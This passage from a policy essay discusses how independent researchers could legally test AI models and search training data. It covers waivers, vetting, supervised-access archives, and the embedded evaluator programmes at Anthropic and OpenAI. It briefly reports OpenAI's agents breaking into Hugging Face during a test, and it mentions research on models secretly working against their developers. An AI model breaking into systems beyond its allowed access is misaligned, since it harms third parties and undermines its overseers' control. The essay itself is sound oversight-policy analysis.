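Congress may soon have a better opportunity to protect good-faith research. In November 2026 three members of the House of Representatives outlined the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports from leading developers. One of them, Celeste Maloy, said that it "brings in an outside set of eyes to check their work" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The announcement mentions no protection for independent researchers. If the final bill has a federal agency judge these outside checks,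 researchers could use the argument that worked for generic drug makers, that the agency needs evidence which the law currently discourages people from collecting.

### Claims that a developer cannot waive

A developer can waive only its own claims. Suppose the university team gets the chat model to recite a chapter of a virology textbook and publishes the chapter as evidence. The developer may have promised not to sue, but the publisher still owns the copyright. If the model also reveals someone's medical history, the developer cannot waive that person's rights under data protection law. The developer's promise to confirm that the team acted in good faith might help in court, but it would not prevent anyone from bringing a claim.

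The same problem affects products that combine several companies' technology. If a bank adopts HackerOne's framework for a chatbot built on OpenAI's model, the bank can permit tests of its own system but cannot waive OpenAI's legal claims. Under HackerOne's wording, "third parties are not bound".

GitHub has a partial solution for security reports. Before sharing details of a flaw that also affects another company, it tells the researcher and gets that company to commit not to sue. AI developers could do the same when a flaw affects a cloud provider or a business that uses their model. They could hardly get that commitment from millions of authors whose work is in a training corpus, so only a law could remove that many claims at once.

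### Bad actors who claim good faith

Someone who wants to make a pathogen can also claim to be a researcher to get this protection. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on how people behaved, so anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules would lose it. This reply works well for the promise not to sue, because a company's terms of service are unlikely to deter a terrorist and the police could still investigate. It is weaker for the promise not to close accounts, because a court that later finds bad faith cannot take back instructions the model has already given.

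Checking people in advance reduces this risk. Suppose a company flags 1,000 accounts for questions about dangerous biology, and 50 of them belong to genuine researchers (the numbers here are invented). If all 50 say they are researchers, and one in five of the other 950 users says the same, only 21% of the 240 claims are true. If the company instead requires a university to vouch for each person, and all 50 researchers but only one in 100 of the others can arrange that, about 84% of the claims are true. Nine or ten false claims would still get through, so the company might reasonably keep monitoring the most dangerous tests.

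Companies that vet researchers themselves can exclude their critics. Longpre and colleagues therefore want universities, non-profits or a public research programme to do the vetting. Each organisation would have its own access keys and take responsibility for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role for researchers studying Meta's user data. Companies could still undermine the arrangement by working with only a few friendly organisations.

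Vetting would also exclude some useful people. Reid Southen, an artist whom Midjourney repeatedly banned, might not have had a university to vouch for him. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting researchers like him appeal a suspension, with published criteria and preferably an independent reviewer.

Disclosure duties give the developer time to fix a flaw before criminals learn about it, but they can also delay bad news. Anthropic asks researchers to wait for its written confirmation before they tell anyone about a security flaw, and its policy sets no deadline for giving it. OpenAI's 2023 programme also required permission, though the company aimed to give it within 90 days (SiliconANGLE, 2023). A fixed limit would suit safety research better, but even 90 days can be too long for some flaws, such as a tendency to encourage delusions, where warning users is more urgent than keeping the flaw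 from criminals.

### When immunity is not enough

Besides protection from patent suits, generic drug makers needed samples of brand-name drugs to show that their generics worked like the originals. Some brand-name companies refused to sell samples, and Mylan sued Celgene over such a refusal in 2014. In 2019, 35 years after the Hatch-Waxman Act, Congress passed the CREATES Act, which lets generic makers sue for samples on commercially reasonable terms.

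AI researchers would face the same problem sooner, because only the developer can lawfully supply a closed model's weights or training corpus, whereas Bolar could buy its ingredient from another manufacturer.

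## Supervised access to material that stays with its owner

An AI developer can let researchers study a corpus or a model without giving them a copy. Some archives of medical records and copyrighted books already provide access this way.

If the university team wants to search the developer's corpus, it first submits an application describing the search and why it wants to do it. The developer, or a committee acting for it, then vets the team, for example by asking the university to vouch for each member. The team works in a secure environment, such as a remote desktop that displays files but blocks downloads. A checker reads any results before they leave this environment, and might release a list of sources but withhold the passages. The team then publishes under terms it accepted at the start, which may let the developer comment before publication or remove secrets.

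This procedure suits trade secrets, which stay protected under a confidentiality agreement. It also reduces privacy risks, though European data protection law applies even when a researcher only reads a record on a screen. Copyright is less of a problem because the team takes no works away. Searching the works may still require copying them into an index, but an American court approved a similar index in the HathiTrust case.

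Even under supervised access, some third-party rights still apply. A text supplier's contract may forbid showing its articles to outsiders, and copyright still covers any long passages the research team wants to quote. Others can check the team's work only if the holder of the material gives them access too.

### Genomes, drug trials and library books

In 2007 the NIH began sharing genetic and health data through an archive called dbGaP. Scientists need their university's support to apply, and a committee of government staff checks that each project fits what the study's participants agreed to. Dina Paltoo and colleagues reported in 2014 that dbGaP had given 2,221 investigators access to data, leading to 924 publications. The committees had approved about 70% of nearly 18,000 requests. Each request covers a single dataset, so one project may need many.

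Approved scientists could usually download the data, so the NIH relied on their promises about how they would handle it. The NIH can also change who qualifies for access, and in April 2025 it barred institutions in China, Russia and four other countries.

Even summary results can reveal whether a particular person or work is in the data. In 2008 Nils Homer and colleagues showed that someone who already had a person's DNA profile could often tell from a study's group averages whether that person had taken part. The NIH took such averages off its public pages and did not restore most of them until 2018. A publisher could similarly learn from a list of matches in a training corpus that the developer had copied its books, so a developer would have its own reasons to check results before they are released.

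UK Biobank holds health records and genetic data from 500,000 volunteers, and more than 30,000 researchers had registered to use it by 2023. It used to send researchers copies of the data but now normally requires them to work on its cloud platform. It has charged £3,000 to £9,000 for three years' access, which a small safety team could probably afford. In 2023 *The Observer* reported that UK Biobank had shared data with insurance companies, although it had once said that insurers would not get any. UK Biobank replied that its promise applied to information about identifiable people.

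In the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project, the drug company Johnson & Johnson supplies data from its clinical trials, but academics at Yale decide who may use them. By 2018 YODA had received roughly 100 requests and approved about nine in ten. Demand was lower than many people had expected. Ann Marie Navar and colleagues found that by the end of 2015 researchers had requested only about 15% of the 3,255 trials available through YODA and two similar services.

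Researchers with supervised access can overturn a company's claims. In 2001 a paper funded by the company that became GlaxoSmithKline reported that the antidepressant paroxetine was safe and effective in adolescents. The company later let an independent team examine the patients' records, but only through a remote desktop. The team needed about 1,000 hours to review a third of the 77,000 pages. In 2015 it reported that the drug had worked no better than a placebo and had caused serious harm, including suicidal behaviour. The company's restrictions slowed the work so much that a less patient team might have given up.

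The HathiTrust Research Center lets scholars analyse more than 17 million scanned volumes, many of them still in copyright. Each scholar gets a virtual computer with two modes. The scholar installs software in the first mode, which has internet access but cannot open the protected books, then analyses the books in the second, which can open them but cannot reach the wider internet. Staff review the results before releasing them. An AI developer could set up a similar system for its corpus, and the university team could bring its own search program.

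### How GISAID treated its users

GISAID is a database where laboratories share virus genomes. Its users must credit the laboratories that supplied the data and try to collaborate with them, and may not pass the data on. These rules encourage laboratories to share early, because they have less reason to fear that someone else will publish their discovery first.

In March 2023 Florence Débarre, an evolutionary biologist, noticed that Chinese scientists had uploaded data to GISAID, a genetic database. The data came from the Wuhan market linked to many of the first known COVID-19 cases. She and her colleagues found raccoon dog DNA in samples that had tested positive for the virus, which was evidence that animals able to carry the virus had been at the market but not proof that they were infected. GISAID then hid the data at the Chinese scientists' request. When Débarre's group published its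 analysis, GISAID accused the group of breaking its rules and temporarily suspended the members' access. The group said it had offered to collaborate.

GISAID had a real interest in protecting its suppliers, but it wrote the rules, judged the case and controlled the user accounts. *Science* reported the following month that some researchers would not criticise GISAID openly because they feared losing access. An AI developer that runs its own research archive would have even more power over its critics, because it would also own the material.

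### Lawyers in OpenAI's training data

OpenAI has already let its opponents in court inspect training data, though a developer might object that its corpus is too large or too sensitive for outsiders to see. In September 2024, it agreed with a group of authors who were suing it that their representatives could examine the data at its San Francisco office on a computer with no internet connection. The representatives had to sign confidentiality agreements, could not bring recording devices, and could take notes but not copy the data into them.

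In the New York Times case, OpenAI provided two virtual machines for searching its training data. By November 2024, the publishers' lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching for the publishers' articles. OpenAI's engineers then erased the search results saved on one of the machines. They recovered much of the material but not the original file names and folders, and the publishers said they had to redo a week of work. The publishers had no reason to think OpenAI had erased the results on purpose, and OpenAI blamed a change to the machine that the publishers had requested.

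The university team would run the same kind of search, so the material's size and secrecy cannot make it impractical. The accident suggests researchers should be able to keep a backup of their results with someone other than the developer. But the publishers had a judge who could settle disputes and enough money for lawyers and experts. They also wanted evidence for a trial, whereas a safety team needs to publish what it finds.

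### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and desks, and could use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do.

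Anthropic cannot veto what these evaluators publish, as Boero (2026) also reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. These terms are clearly better than those for the earlier review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which Anthropic could have blocked. The company can still require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what belongs in them. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

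The categories can cover a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss after Anthropic's heavy redactions, so readers can see roughly where the gaps are. But METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second opinion on it would be especially useful.

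### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors.

Apollo is studying whether models secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run and test versions of the model saved during training. Goodfire will analyse models' internal activity, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

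Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can question a handful of models, read their unedited reasoning, and review selected alignment tests and past transcripts. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete report.

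| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI and Apollo | Publishers suing OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's risk staff use them | A few models, selected tests and transcripts | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Searches of training data |
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each person | OpenAI | The publishers, under court rules |
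| Redaction | Set categories, which Anthropic interprets | Non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Confidentiality rules limit use to the case |
| Delay | Anthropic reviews reports first | OpenAI reviews the report first | OpenAI can ask for a delay | Most of a year between suing and searching |
| Funding | METR raises its own money | No fee; OpenAI pays for computing | OpenAI supplies computing | The publishers pay their experts |

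The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. If Transluce found a similar problem in an unreleased model, it could tell the board's committee but not the public.

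OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is reasonable for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but less so for a finding that the company's monitoring has missed something for months.

Conversations with staff are also disputed. Apollo may publish what it learns from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if employees who are not on an approved list contact Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for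 such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

By early December, Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, but they know about the dispute because Apollo had negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes as essential. Without that right, a narrow study that found nothing might have looked like evidence that there were no problems.

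These arrangements come closer to what the university team needs than anything a customer can get. Apollo's agreement includes relevant training data, and Goodfire can study a model's internal activity. But neither company has announced that outside researchers may apply to search the full corpus.

### When the law opens the door

Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply under the EU's Digital Services Act for internal data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. Their project must also help people understand or reduce serious risks to society in the EU.

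A national regulator vets the researchers and has up to 80 working days to decide. A platform concerned about its trade secrets can propose another way to provide the data, but the regulator makes the final decision. The European Commission has enforced a related rule on researchers' access to public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access.

The law applies to platforms and search engines, not to AI developers in general. Researchers might be able to use it to study how X's Grok chatbot affects people on the platform, but it gives them no general right to examine model weights or training data.

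Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign the safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators assess their most capable models. They may skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched and found no qualified evaluator. The company chooses the evaluators. The code allows for deep access to a model but does not require the company to let evaluators search its corpus.

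Regulators can demand more access. Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to help, and require access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. This could let the experts run experiments on the weights without taking a copy. The Act also lets national authorities see the training data of systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Outside researchers cannot apply to use either power.

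Starting in 2028, the US state of Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor could check whether a company follows its own safety rules without examining its corpus or weights, so the audits may not answer questions like the university team's. But because they are mandatory, they will continue even if a company no longer wants to admit outsiders.

### Can a company choose its own examiner?

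The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

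METR has nevertheless been willing to contradict Anthropic. In its November review, METR thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. METR also does not seem short of money, having reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Anthropic's power to withdraw access is a bigger problem. The company compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill might soften a report without being asked.

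Companies can also turn examiners away. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute a month before it announced METR's access. An assessor that hoped to sell itself to a company it examines would have an obvious reason to please that company. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire is said to have refused, which suggests that it is independent.

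Even an excellent embedded team cannot replace many outsiders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the embedded team has a 60% chance of finding a particular flaw and each of 20 outside teams has a 5% chance, all working independently. The chance that at least one outside team finds it is 64%, and adding the embedded team raises this to 86%. But outsiders cannot find a flaw that appears only in an unreleased model, so some flaws are much harder to find when a company offers only embedded access or only outside access.

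Anthropic replies that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Privacy is a good reason not to publish users' conversations. Thieves also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached anything sensitive.

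These are strong arguments against putting everything on the internet, and fairly strong ones against sending weights to a university. They do not justify restricting a company's secure environment to people the company chooses. UK Biobank protects very personal information while admitting thousands of researchers it did not recruit. An AI developer may have more to lose from one leak, and it would need staff to supervise visitors and check results, so it could reasonably start with a few projects and charge fees to cover the cost.

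Someone other than the developer could choose those projects, as Yale does for Johnson & Johnson's trials and regulators do for platform data. The developer could still object to a particular person on security grounds, but it would have to give a reason to a body it did not control. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. The most important detail for the university team will be whether researchers can apply without an invitation from Anthropic.
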